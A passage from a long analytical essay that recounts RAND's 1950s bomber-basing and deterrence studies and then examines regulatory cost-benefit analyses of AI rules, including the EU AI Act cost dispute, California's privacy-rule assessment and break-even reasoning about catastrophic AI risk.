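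Wartime operations researchers took equipment as given and worked out how best to use it, for example how large a convoy should be. Systems analysis deals with weapons and bases that don't exist yet, and with an enemy who has years to adapt to them. The analyst compares whole systems, for example a bomber together with the tankers, airfields, fuel and defenses it needs. She first sets an objective, such as destroying a certain list of targets, and works out what each system would cost to achieve it. Then she varies the assumptions to see whether the ranking changes. She also assumes the enemy will respond to each system in the way that would damage it most.

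### A bomber the Air Force did not want

RAND's first large attempt to model nuclear strategy failed. The mathematician Edwin Paxson and his team looked for the best bomber for an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. After comparing a huge number of combinations of aircraft and bombs, they recommended in 1950 a large fleet of cheap, slow turboprop planes, many of them decoys to overwhelm Soviet defenses. The Air Force wanted fast jets and rejected the advice.

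Histories of RAND, among them Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), attribute the officers' objections to Paxson's analysis partly to pilots' love of speed. But the officers also had a good argument: Paxson had counted the cost of the planes that would be shot down and ignored the crews. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a slow bomber costs $1 million and the defenders shoot down 40% of them, while a fast one costs $4 million and they shoot down 20%. The average aircraft loss per bomber sent is then $400,000 for the slow bomber and $800,000 for the fast one, so the slow one looks twice as good. But it also loses twice as many crews. Each slow bomber sent saves $400,000 and loses an extra fifth of a crew on average, so it is the better choice only for someone who values a whole crew at less than $2 million.

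More calculation could not have fixed this, because the objective was wrong. Charles Hitch, who led RAND's economists, later wrote a good deal about how analysts should choose objectives.

### Where to put the airfields

RAND's next important study began in the summer of 1951, when the Air Force's headquarters staff asked RAND about bases for its nuclear bombers. In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the chief of staff, asked for the work to go faster. Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, an admiring collection of writings by Albert Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, say the question was how Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, should base itself overseas. Hitch offered the question to Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had just spent several years at a company that made prefabricated houses. Wohlstetter at first thought it was a routine logistics problem, but he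 changed his mind over a weekend.

The Air Force already planned to keep most of its roughly 1,600 B-47s in the United States in peacetime and move them to about 70 overseas bases when war began. The B-47, its main bomber, could attack targets up to 1,750 nautical miles away without refueling, but the Soviet industrial heartland was at least 3,300 nautical miles from bases in the United States. For fiscal year 1952 alone, Congress had appropriated $3.5 billion for bases at home and abroad.

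In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) considered how far a base was from its targets, the best places to enter Soviet airspace, supplies at home, and the airfields from which Soviet bombers would attack it. Being close to the Soviet Union shortens the flight to the target and gives bombers a choice of routes, but it also makes them easier for the enemy to attack. About five-sixths of the planned overseas bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, where radar would give little warning. Wohlstetter and colleagues asked how many bombers could still fly after a Soviet first strike, whereas the Air Force had been asking how to get its bombers within range.

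They compared four ways of operating bombers. The bombers could fly from overseas bases near the Soviet Union, as planned but with better defenses, or from overseas bases farther back. They could also be based at home and refuel either from tankers in the air or during brief stops at simple overseas airfields. Each system had to destroy the same set of Soviet industrial targets while its own bases were under atomic attack. The table gives each system's cost over three years in billions of dollars and, in parentheses, the number of B-47s needed to replace those destroyed on the ground.

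| System | Soviets use 30 atomic bombs against the bombers | 120 bombs | 240 bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home bases, refueling at overseas airfields | 22.4 (40) | 26.4 (395) | 34.3 (913) |
| Home bases, refueling in the air | 40.1 (22) | 45.9 (256) | 63.7 (977) |
| Overseas bases near the Soviet Union | 32.5 (580) | 47.1 (1,500) | 64.4 (3,020) |

Refueling in the air is expensive because the tankers need fuel too. Reaching a target 3,600 nautical miles away costs three times as much as reaching one at 1,750, and a target at 5,200 costs ten times as much. Permanent overseas bases raise a bomber wing's peacetime cost by more than half. A refueling airfield adds about 15% to the three-year cost. A wing needs only two or three hours there, at irregular times, so an attacker would probably find the airfield empty.

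Some of the results were hard to guess. With 120 Soviet bombs, for example, a compromise between distant bases and vulnerable ones was worse than either. Bases at a middle distance around the Soviet Union brought the cost to about $54 billion, and bases in Labrador and Newfoundland brought it to about $78 billion. Bombers there still needed many tankers, were outside the American radar network, and could not count on enough warning to escape.

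Even bombers in the United States were in danger. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a single mass attack with 120 bombs would destroy 75 to 85% of the medium bombers at home if warning was poor, and less than 20% if it was good. Out of 1,600 bombers, about 320 would survive with poor warning and about 1,300 with good warning. Doubling the fleet on the same bases would leave only about 640 survivors if warning was poor, so better radar and faster takeoffs would save more bombers than a second fleet would add.

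### Favoring the losing side

Wohlstetter and colleagues did not know how many bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956 or how well its defenses would work. As Zarate and Sokolski describe it, Wohlstetter handled such uncertainties by making assumptions that favored the system he expected to lose, so if it still lost, nobody could blame the result on the assumptions.

The 1954 study makes several choices that favor the systems that lose its comparison. Its costs leave out fuel, runways and staff destroyed at the overseas bases, which would have made those bases look worse. It also assumes that half of the overseas system's strikes use an especially careful deployment that keeps bombers on the ground only briefly. For both losing systems, it assumes the cheaper tactic of holding some bombers in reserve, although Air Force doctrine was to send nearly all of them.

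The Air Force's best argument for overseas bases was speed. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, noted that a force based overseas might make more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from home. They said the Air Force gave such timing great weight, while most of RAND's formal analyses left it out. In the 1954 study, they and their colleagues assumed that each overseas bomber flew twice as often, and found that the home-based force still destroyed targets faster for the same money, because too much of the overseas system's budget went to supplies, defenses and planes that never took off.

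They also fixed the budget at $40 billion and counted the targets each force would destroy. If the Soviets had 120 bombs, the force that refueled at overseas airfields would destroy 501 targets, the force based overseas 165, and the force refueled in the air 88. If Soviet strength exceeded what each system had prepared for, the totals fell to 265, 67 and 13. If every ally withdrew its airfields, the preferred force would still destroy 206 targets, but only by sending its crews on one-way missions ending in the nearest neutral country.

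The table of costs suggests that the ranking did not depend on a high estimate of Soviet power. If the Soviets had destroyed no bombers on the ground, the 580 replacement bombers would have been unnecessary, and the cost of overseas bases would have fallen from $32.5 billion to about $27 billion. That is still more than the $22 billion for home bases with refueling abroad. Leaving out the money spent on defending the bases lowers both figures by a similar amount. This is only a rough check, because the planners could have redesigned the systems for such an easy war.

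The study assumed that every system's home bases were deep inside the American radar network, giving crews enough warning to fly the bombers away before an attack arrived. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that many real bases were too close to the edge of the network for that. The preferred system depended most on this assumption because it based its bombers at home throughout the war.

Wohlstetter and Hoffman, who both helped write the study, also knew that its remedy would not last. Their *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (February 1954), which came out two months before the full study, said that the defenses recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles that arrived with essentially no warning. Keeping bombers at home and flying them away in time was good advice for a few years, but judging a force by what would be left after an attack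 was useful for much longer.

### What the Air Force changed

RAND circulated the main findings in a shorter report in March 1953, and Wohlstetter and his team briefed officers for several months. Zarate and Sokolski say many officers resisted at first, "even reflexively", but that by late 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion and begun planning to move its primary bases home. The final report therefore calls the original plan the "formerly programmed" system. This is better evidence of a change of mind than exists for most models, because the old plan was written down and budgeted before the analysts started.

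It is less clear how much of the change the analysts caused. In the final report, Wohlstetter and colleagues themselves attribute the revisions to the growing Soviet nuclear stockpile. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953, between RAND's first report and the Air Force's decision. The Air Force was also already planning to fly its heavy bombers from home bases with stops at overseas airfields, so the preferred system extended a familiar method to the B-47.

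Historians weigh these facts differently. Bruce Smith, who wrote a history of RAND in the 1960s, treats the study as a real influence and gives much of the credit to the persistence of the briefings. Kaplan puts more weight on what Strategic Air Command wanted for its own reasons. Its commander, Curtis LeMay, had long wanted a force that could strike from the United States without depending on allies. Kaplan reports that LeMay told a government adviser in 1957 that he would destroy the Soviet bombers before they left the ground if he saw them massing. Expecting to strike first would have given him much less reason to spend money on surviving a Soviet first strike.

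The Air Force seems to have adopted the parts of the advice it liked. It soon stopped following the recommendation to rely mainly on ground refueling. Its next bomber, the B-52, flew from home bases and refueled in the air, which Wohlstetter and colleagues had found far more expensive than ground refueling for that aircraft too. From 1957, Strategic Air Command also kept some B-47s on alert at overseas bases, ready to take off quickly. The study probably hastened the move home and gave the Air Force a better reason for it, but nobody can say what the Air Force would have done without RAND, given the Soviet bombs and the new aircraft.

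### Having weapons and keeping them

The base study was about how to fight a war cheaply and dealt with preventing one only in passing. A follow-up study, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956), made prevention its main subject and recommended 50 measures to get more warning, save more aircraft and recover faster after an attack. Strategic Air Command needed hours, and sometimes days, to assemble crews, planes and bombs. The analysts said that none of this implied an attack was imminent, and that matching the Soviet Union plane for plane was irrelevant to deterrence.

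Wohlstetter took the argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), which *Foreign Affairs* published in shortened form in January 1959. He began by complaining that the shock of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, had almost worn off and that Western defense policy had nearly returned to its old assumptions. He attacked the belief that two countries with nuclear weapons automatically deter each other.

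To deter an attack, a country needs weapons that would still work after one. Wohlstetter called this a second-strike capability and listed its requirements. The force must operate safely in peacetime for years, without accidents or false alarms. The weapons must survive an attack, and the surviving commanders must receive an order to retaliate. The bombers or missiles must then reach enemy territory, get past its defenses and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or dispersed.

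Suppose that each of the five steps in retaliating, including surviving the attack, has an 80% chance of success. About 33% of the force gets through. If the chance of surviving the attack falls to 20%, only about 8% gets through, and the country would need four times as many weapons to make up the difference. A peacetime count of weapons would be the same in both cases.

The paper's other main idea is that deterrence depends on what else the attacker has to fear. Wohlstetter drew on Roberta Wohlstetter's research on Pearl Harbor. In 1941 the chief of Japan's naval staff compared his country to a patient who might die in surgery but would certainly waste away without it. A government facing a disastrous defeat, or a revolt among its allies, might see a surprise nuclear attack as the smaller risk. A protected force is meant to ensure that attacking always looks worse than the alternatives,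 however bad those are.

One practical result was the fail-safe procedure. Commanders who wait for certainty may lose their bombers on the ground, but attacking on a mistaken warning starts a war by accident. Under fail-safe, the bombers take off when a warning is ambiguous, fly to an agreed point and turn back unless they receive an explicit order to go on, so a false alarm wastes only fuel. The procedure is a good example of analysts inventing an option instead of ranking existing ones, though the Air Force took years to adopt it.

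*The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a February 1959 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine about Wohlstetter's paper, accepted that the United States must count only what it would have left after an attack. It concluded that American strength must therefore be "overwhelming", although Wohlstetter's team had called that kind of race for size irrelevant. In the magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter replied to a general who had read the paper as an argument for abandoning foreign bases. He wrote that he considered such bases indispensable and had discussed only their role in supporting the nuclear force.

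### The missing Soviet missiles

In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 election. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably no more than six.

This doesn't affect the base study, which dealt with bombers and ranked the top systems in the same order for 30, 120 and 240 Soviet bombs. Zarate and Sokolski also point out that Wohlstetter rejected the missile-gap argument in a memorandum to Kennedy's campaign, because he thought a larger American force would not solve the problem. But his claim that the balance was delicate depended on the enemy being able to destroy most of the American force, as well as on the logic of survival.

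A toy example shows how much the threat to American bombers depended on the number of Soviet missiles. It assumes 40 bomber bases and missiles that each have an even chance of destroying the base they target. With 500 missiles, the attacker can fire 12 at every base, and almost no bases survive. With 25 missiles, about 69% of the bases survive, and with five, about 94% do. Dispersing and protecting the bombers is sound advice in every case. But with five missiles, only a mad or very badly informed Soviet leader would expect to escape retaliation.

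With the corrected numbers, Wohlstetter's reasoning implies that the Soviet Union was the side that should have worried about a first strike. It had only a few missiles, which sat on open launch pads and took hours to prepare, and far fewer long-range bombers than the United States. Kaplan describes how officials in Washington planned such a strike during the Berlin crisis of 1961, after the new estimates had shown how small the Soviet force was. Kennedy didn't use the plan. But *The Delicate Balance of Terror* had taught its readers to think about American vulnerability, and they couldn't have learned from its logic that the Soviet force was the more vulnerable one.

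Wohlstetter's defenders can reply that the Soviet Union did build hundreds of missiles later in the 1960s, and that by then the United States had put its own in underground silos and submarines. On this reading, Wohlstetter was early rather than wrong, and a country that waits until it is certain of the enemy's numbers may act too late to protect anything. This is a fair defense of the protective measures but a weaker defense of the urgency, whose consequences included a large American missile program that the Soviet Union then set out to match.

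### What the numbers left out

The political scientist Philip Green made the most sustained attack on this style of reasoning in *Deadly Logic* (1966). He argued that nuclear strategists presented political and moral judgments as technical findings, and that citizens who might have disputed the judgments felt unqualified to dispute the calculations. Kaplan ends his history with a related complaint, that strategists who had no experience of nuclear war to learn from came to treat their theory as reality.

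The base study gives Green some support. It scores each system by the number of Soviet industrial targets destroyed (501, 165 and 88), and the targets are in cities. Wohlstetter's scores do not count the people who would die there, much as Paxson had left out the American crews. The comparison also does not address whether destroying Soviet industry would serve any purpose once a war had begun.

In the analysts' partial defense, the Air Force had already decided what the bombers were for, and Wohlstetter and colleagues did consider other aims. They conceded that overseas bases would have advantages for attacking advancing armies, where the targets change quickly. In a 1968 essay, Wohlstetter went further and argued that an analyst should criticize the government's objectives as well as its methods, because a government's aims often conflict and some are not worth what it takes to achieve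 them. The base study applied this kind of criticism thoroughly to airfields but hardly at all to the bombing of cities.

RAND's staff also knew how their method could go wrong. Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann wrote *Ten Common Pitfalls* (1957) for their colleagues, and used the word "modelism" for caring more about the model than about the world. They and their colleague Edward Quade, who published a longer list in the 1960s, warned against analyses that carefully treat chance errors, such as how far a bomb lands from its target, but neglect larger unknowns, such as what the enemy intends. Such lists are useful, but they rely on analysts to judge their own work.

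For several years, almost nobody else could check Wohlstetter's analysis, because the base study and its follow-up were top secret. Readers of *Foreign Affairs* saw his conclusions without the tables behind them. Wohlstetter criticized eminent scientists, with reason, for relying on their reputations when they gave advice on strategy, but in 1959 outsiders also had to take his word that American bases were vulnerable. Writing down a study's assumptions lets people criticize them only if they are allowed to read the study.

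Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who had helped create operations research during World War II, objected that Wohlstetter had never imagined himself ordering the attack he considered a sane choice for the Soviets. Wohlstetter cited Pearl Harbor in reply. Japan's government had gambled despite having a great deal to lose, because its other prospects looked worse. The example shows that leaders can take terrible risks, but it is weaker evidence about nuclear war, since Japan's leaders did not expect to lose their cities within hours.

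This disagreement was about the probability of a Soviet attack. The base study had not needed to estimate that probability, because one arrangement was cheaper whether the Soviets dropped 30 bombs or 240, and apparently even if they dropped none. Officers who disagreed about Soviet intentions could therefore still agree on where to put the airfields. But how much to spend on protection, and how worried to be, depend on how likely an attack is. In the follow-up study, Wohlstetter's team wrote that deterrence depends on "how much of a gamble" an attack would be for the enemy and on the enemy's alternatives. The team could calculate how many bombers would survive, but had no similar way to find out how desperate a Soviet government would have to be to attack.

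## Compulsory cost-benefit analysis of AI rules

Regulators in the United States and Europe usually have to publish a regulatory impact analysis before they adopt a costly rule. The analysis estimates the rule's costs and benefits and compares it with alternatives. Defenders say this makes rulemaking more transparent, because opponents can challenge the agency's specific assumptions. Outsiders could not check Wohlstetter's base study, because the Air Force kept it secret. American agencies have worked this way since 1981, so compulsory models have a longer record than any of the voluntary models of AI.

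### Who has to publish what

In the United States, the duty to analyze costs and benefits comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. Agencies send their significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in the White House. If a rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, they attach an estimate of its costs and benefits and explain why the benefits justify the costs. The order states that some costs and benefits are hard to measure. According to the Congressional Research Service, OIRA's central role has changed little since President Reagan's 1981 order.

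OIRA's parent body, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains in Circular A-4 how to make the estimate. An agency sets a baseline of what would happen without the rule, compares the rule and its alternatives with it, and discounts later effects. Under President Biden, OMB (2023) replaced the circular's 2003 text. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, the change resulted from a Biden order that President Trump has since revoked. In January 2025 Trump also told OMB to restore the 2003 text.

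The choice of version matters for distant dangers because the discount rates differ. The 2003 version uses 3% and 7% a year, and the 2023 version used 2%. Preventing $1 million of damage 30 years from now is worth $552,000 today at 2%, $412,000 at 3% and $131,000 at 7%. Trump's order also told agencies to find ten rules to repeal for each new one, and it capped the total cost of new rules regardless of their benefits.

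The European Commission assesses its own major proposals and compares several options, including doing nothing new. Its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines the draft assessment. The board's opinion on the draft for the AI Act, *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*, was positive, but it was a second opinion, which the Commission needs only when the first is negative.

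California requires a full assessment of any regulation with an economic impact above $50 million in a year. The state's Department of Finance comments on the assessment, and the agency must publish the comments and any reply. On the standard form, which the California Privacy Protection Agency used for its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* in 2025, agencies are asked for total costs in dollars but only "encouraged" to estimate benefits in dollars.

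### Thirty billion euros or three

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 placed most of its duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that assesses students or decides school admissions. The cost figures came mainly from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS wrote for the Commission with two consultancies. They estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system if the company wasn't already doing any of the required work.

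That July the Center for Data Innovation published a much larger figure, estimating that the Act would add 17% to all AI spending and cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. Headlines gave the cost as $36 billion. The center belongs to ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, and ITIF (2021) called the law the most restrictive regulation of AI in the world. The study's team replied to the center two months later in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

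The disagreement is easy to write down. If *I* is total AI investment from 2021 to 2025, *h* the share of it that goes into high-risk systems, and *n* the share of the required work that companies would not do anyway, then

$$\text{cost}=I\times h\times 0.17\times n$$

CEPS thinks the center probably multiplied the highest estimate of *I* by 17%, in effect setting *h* and *n* to 1. A total of €30 billion then implies investment of about €176 billion. CEPS had assumed that 10% of AI systems are high-risk, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. The center also claimed that sectors making up 35% of the economy count as high-risk, but CEPS pointed out that the Act covers only particular uses within a sector.

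Ben Mueller, who wrote the center's report, seemed to agree about the crux. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), he says the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not tell for the remaining 40%. The sample wasn't random, but the table shows how much the unclear cases matter.

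| Share of AI that is high-risk | Cost if companies do none of the work already | Cost if they already do half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the center's headline) | €30 billion | €15 billion |
| 58% (appliedAI, counting every unclear case) | €17.4 billion | €8.7 billion |
| 35% (the center's share of sectors) | €10.5 billion | €5.3 billion |
| 18% (appliedAI, clear cases only) | €5.4 billion | €2.7 billion |
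| 10% (CEPS) | €3 billion | €1.5 billion |
| 5% (the Commission's low end) | €1.5 billion | €0.8 billion |

The center's headline was wrong, since nobody thinks all AI is high-risk. But the Commission's range was also a guess about how people would interpret a legal text that was still changing.

The center also said a small business could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product. CEPS estimated that it would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for checking products, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The center probably got its figure by adding the one-off cost to the yearly one. The German MEP Axel Voss (2022) wrote that compliance would cut an average small or medium-sized company's profit by 40%, assuming €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin, which implies the same €400,000.

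If the company spreads the higher set-up cost over five years, it pays about €137,000 a year, or 14% of Voss's profit figure. CEPS was right about the arithmetic, but €10 million is the EU's turnover ceiling for a "small" company, and most small companies are far below it. A company with a turnover of €1 million and the same margin makes a profit of €100,000, so even the corrected bill would exceed that.

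Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission left some of the study's cost categories out of its own assessment, and that the center treated the two documents as one. Headlines on both sides hid this. Commission staff told reporters that they excluded the quality management system because most companies making AI already had one. In the equation, this set *n* to zero for the largest item. Haataja and Bryson think cost analysis can uncover "assumptions and failures of coherence that might otherwise be overlooked", as it did here.

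### California prices a privacy rule

California's privacy agency, which voters created in 2020, drafted rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and automated decisions. Companies would have to notify people before using software to make important decisions about them, let them opt out, and explain the results on request. The draft also covered some profiling of workers and students, behavioral advertising, and the use of personal data to train AI.

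The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) put the first-year cost of its proposed rules at $3.5 billion for about 52,000 businesses. The rules on automated decisions accounted for $835 million of that, with a range of $358 million to $1.4 billion, and for another $125 million to $250 million a year after that. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, the consultants Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) wrote that the vast majority of the benefits could not be quantified. They put a dollar value on only one, a reduction in cybercrime against businesses, worth $1.5 billion in 2027 and rising to $66 billion in 2036. All of that benefit came from the audits and risk assessments, so they gave no dollar value for any benefit of the automated-decision rules.

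The California Chamber of Commerce paid for a review by Genest and Williams (2024), *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*. They objected that the agency had counted wages but not pensions or health insurance, which alone would add over $1 billion. They also said it had left out companies based in other states and the continuing cost of running a second, human process for everyone who opts out. Their most damaging objection was about the $66 billion.

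To project cybercrime losses, the consultants divided the total percentage increase from 2016 to 2023 by the number of years, then compounded the result. Losses from corporate data breaches had grown about 6.3-fold, an increase of 529%, and dividing by eight gives 66% a year. But growth of 66% a year for seven years would be 35-fold. The annual rate that produces a 6.3-fold rise is 30%. Over the 13 years to 2036, the wrong rate multiplies losses by about 730, and the right one by about 30.

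With the corrected rates, Genest and Williams put the reported losses of California businesses in 2036 at $9.2 billion instead of $105.2 billion. The consultants had multiplied reported losses by five to allow for unreported crime and assumed the rules would prevent 12.6% of the total. Applying both assumptions to the corrected losses gives a benefit of $5.8 billion in 2036, or $1.2 billion without the multiplication by five. The rules' continuing cost was about $1 billion a year, so correcting the arithmetic error alone doesn't reverse the conclusion for 2036. Whether the conclusion holds depends on the other two assumptions, which Genest and Williams had good reasons to doubt. The multiplier for unreported crime came from ransomware alone, and the 12.6% came from a company comparison that did not measure audits.

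The official reviewer, the California Department of Finance (2024), missed the error. It generally accepted the method but asked why investment across the state would rise by nearly 36% by 2036. It also noticed that the assessment described a $6 billion gain in tax revenue as 0.3% of the total, when it was 2 to 3%. The projected rise in investment resulted from the inflated cybercrime savings, but the department did not find this cause, and an opponent with a financial motive did.

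### What changed the rule

The California Privacy Protection Agency's final rule of 2025 covers software only when it replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in a significant decision about a person. The agency removed advertising, the training of AI and most profiling from the automated-decision rules. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lowers the estimated ten-year cost of the whole package from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. The estimate for the automated-decision rules is now $448 million over ten years, compared with the $2 billion to $3 billion that the first estimate implied. The agency expects these rules to reach 10% of the businesses, or 5,233, citing its "knowledge and expertise" for that share.

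The agency decided that every company should already be following a cybersecurity framework, so it cut the audit hours for all of them by 30%. This change is unrelated to the narrower text and accounts for up to $1.5 billion of the $4.9 billion saving.

The estimated benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, although the final rule requires less and starts later. The ten-year window moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037, dropping a year worth $1.5 billion and adding one worth $111 billion, which more than explains the increase. The benefit for 2037 is 67% higher than the benefit for 2036, so the projection still seems to use a growth rate close to the disputed 66%. On the final form, the supposedly lighter alternative has a fifth of the rule's benefits but costs $7.8 billion, compared with $4.8 billion for the rule itself. The agency apparently updated the figures for the rule but not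 those for the alternatives.

Political pressure explains the narrowing better than the cost-benefit analysis does. The first assessment included a looser version of the automated-decision rules that would cut their cost by about 20%, but the agency rejected it as less effective. Nine months later, the agency adopted changes that cut the cost by about 80%. In between, 18 state legislators wrote that the agency had no authority to regulate AI, according to National Law Review's *CA Legislators Charge That Privacy Agency AI Rulemaking Is Beyond Its Authority* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited a 23 April letter in which Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to keep to the task voters had given it. The agency published the narrower text on 9 May.

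The agency's stated reasons support the same conclusion. It repeatedly says it is making a change to simplify implementation for businesses "at this time" or to match other states' laws. It does not argue that any particular provision's costs exceeded its benefits. The analysis still helped opponents, who quoted its $3.5 billion figure and its estimated job losses in their comments. Without the published analysis, they would have had to produce their own estimate, which the agency could have dismissed as lobbying.

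### Whether such analyses improve rules

The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the American evidence in 2008 and concluded that the analyses generally fell far short of the basic standards of economic research. They found little sign that the requirement had greatly improved decisions. They did not recommend abolishing it, because an analysis costs very little compared with a major rule, so even rare improvements could justify the expense. Jerry Ellig and two colleagues later scored the analyses of major rules proposed from 2008 to 2010 and found that their quality was generally low under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama.

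Agencies overestimate the cost of their rules more often than they underestimate it, contrary to what industry usually says. In 2000 Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predictions with later evidence for 28 rules. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 and too low for only three.

Cost-benefit analysis had a notable success with leaded gasoline. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered loosening the limits on lead. Analysts at the Environmental Protection Agency showed that the health benefits of removing it far exceeded the cost to refiners, and in 1985 the agency cut the permitted amount by about 90%. The officials in charge had wanted less regulation, so they had not designed the analysis to support what they already believed.

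It is hard to say how typical that is, because every major rule needs an analysis and researchers have no major rules without one for comparison. Christopher Carrigan and Stuart Shapiro argued in 2017 that analysts usually start work after an agency has chosen its policy, and recommended doing rough calculations earlier. California's assessment fits their complaint, since it appeared after the agency had spent three years gathering comments and drafting.

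### Rules aimed at catastrophe

Neither of these cases put a value on preventing an AI catastrophe. The laws that deal with that danger most directly, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, came from legislatures, which mostly have no duty to publish an impact analysis. Legislative staff in California estimate what a bill will cost the state, which is a much narrower question than whether it does more good than harm. An impact analysis would become compulsory only if a state agency later wrote major regulations under the law.

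SB 53 contains one of the numbers an analyst would need to estimate the law's benefit. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The analyst would also need the probability of such an incident and the amount by which the law reduces it.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for the most capable general-purpose models, so the Commission's assessment could not cover them. Parliament and the member states added those rules during negotiations, and they assess their own amendments only when they think it appropriate. The EU's 2026 changes to the Act mainly postpone the duties for high-risk systems, so the obvious thing to count is the money companies save. So nobody has had to estimate how many lives any of these laws might save.

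### When only the costs can be counted

Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argued in their 2004 book *Priceless* that cost-benefit analysis favors whatever has a price. An agency can estimate auditors' hours, but not the value of avoiding a disaster that has never happened, and in practice an unknown benefit tends to count as zero. The California case gives their argument some support, because the part of the package without dollar benefits shrank the most. It also shows that the analysis can overstate benefits. A doubtful figure for cybercrime stood in for the privacy benefits that were the purpose of the law, and it made the package look worth nearly 60 times its cost.

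Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, answers that an agency can work backward and calculate how large the uncounted benefit would have to be to cover the cost. The 2003 circular also recommends this method, called break-even analysis. Sunstein gives the example of a federal rule on space for wheelchairs in public toilets. The Justice Department could not put a price on dignity and independence, but it calculated that for some toilets the rule would break even if users valued the improvement at less than five cents a visit. That threshold is low enough that few people need a more exact number to judge the rule.

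For a catastrophe, let *C* be the yearly cost of a rule, *L* the loss if the disaster happens and *r* the fraction of the risk that the rule removes. The rule breaks even when the yearly probability of the disaster is

$$p^*=\frac{C}{r\,L}$$

Suppose a rule on testing frontier AI costs $400 million a year and each life is valued at $10 million. The table gives the yearly chance of disaster at which the rule breaks even.

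| Size of the disaster | Rule removes a tenth of the risk | Rule removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 40% | four disasters a year |
| 1 million deaths | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 250 |
| Everyone in the United States | 1 in 850,000 | 1 in 85,000 |

An official doesn't need exact probabilities to reject this rule as protection against accidents that kill a thousand people, because the break-even rate is one every two or three years and nobody expects them that often. For extinction, the break-even point falls within the disputed range, as it did for the government program in the earlier example. The specialists' estimate is about 340 times the break-even point in the table, and the public's lowest answer is less than 1/2,000 of it.

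Someone who accepts the specialists' figure needs to believe only that the rule removes about 0.03% of the risk. Almost any rule passes that test, which should make a careful official suspicious. At these stakes, the rule's cost hardly matters compared with whether it reduces the risk at all. A rule that raised the risk by 0.03%, by pushing development toward less careful companies or countries, would fail the same test. Break-even analysis works for wheelchair access because everybody agrees that more space helps. It can't settle whether restrictions on AI would reduce the danger or, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, increase it.

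The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argued in 2016 that agencies should quantify benefits by writing down a best guess and revising it as evidence arrives. This would be more informative than a break-even point, because an agency that reports only a break-even point doesn't have to say how far above it the true value probably lies. It would also produce the kind of official probability that Narayanan and Kapoor consider illegitimate.

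### Precaution in place of numbers

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, thinks governments can act without a precise estimate of the risk. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the legal site Lawfare, Tokson (2024) argues that their rule against acting on controversial beliefs would invalidate much existing law, because governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification based on risks they can only roughly estimate. When a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. He considered California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, a small step in that direction. Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks after the article appeared.

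Maximin, taken literally, gives less guidance than Tokson suggests. If a testing rule lowers the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%, the worst case is extinction with or without the rule, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. The cautious planner in Jones's spending model faced the same problem. Tokson's own test is whether regulation reduces a "meaningful" risk, which is much more sensible because it compares probabilities. But deciding which risks are meaningful, and that a hostile alien invasion presumably isn't one, requires at least an implicit, rough estimate of their probability.

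Tokson also relies on numbers to explain why AI passes the test. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10% or more, though that holds for only one of the two wordings whose medians Jones reported. He then proposes estimating the risk by multiplying the probabilities of very capable AI, misaligned goals and human extinction, using precedents such as chess programs and invasive species. This is a shorter version of Carlsmith's chain, and the same dispute over how to multiply the steps applies to it.

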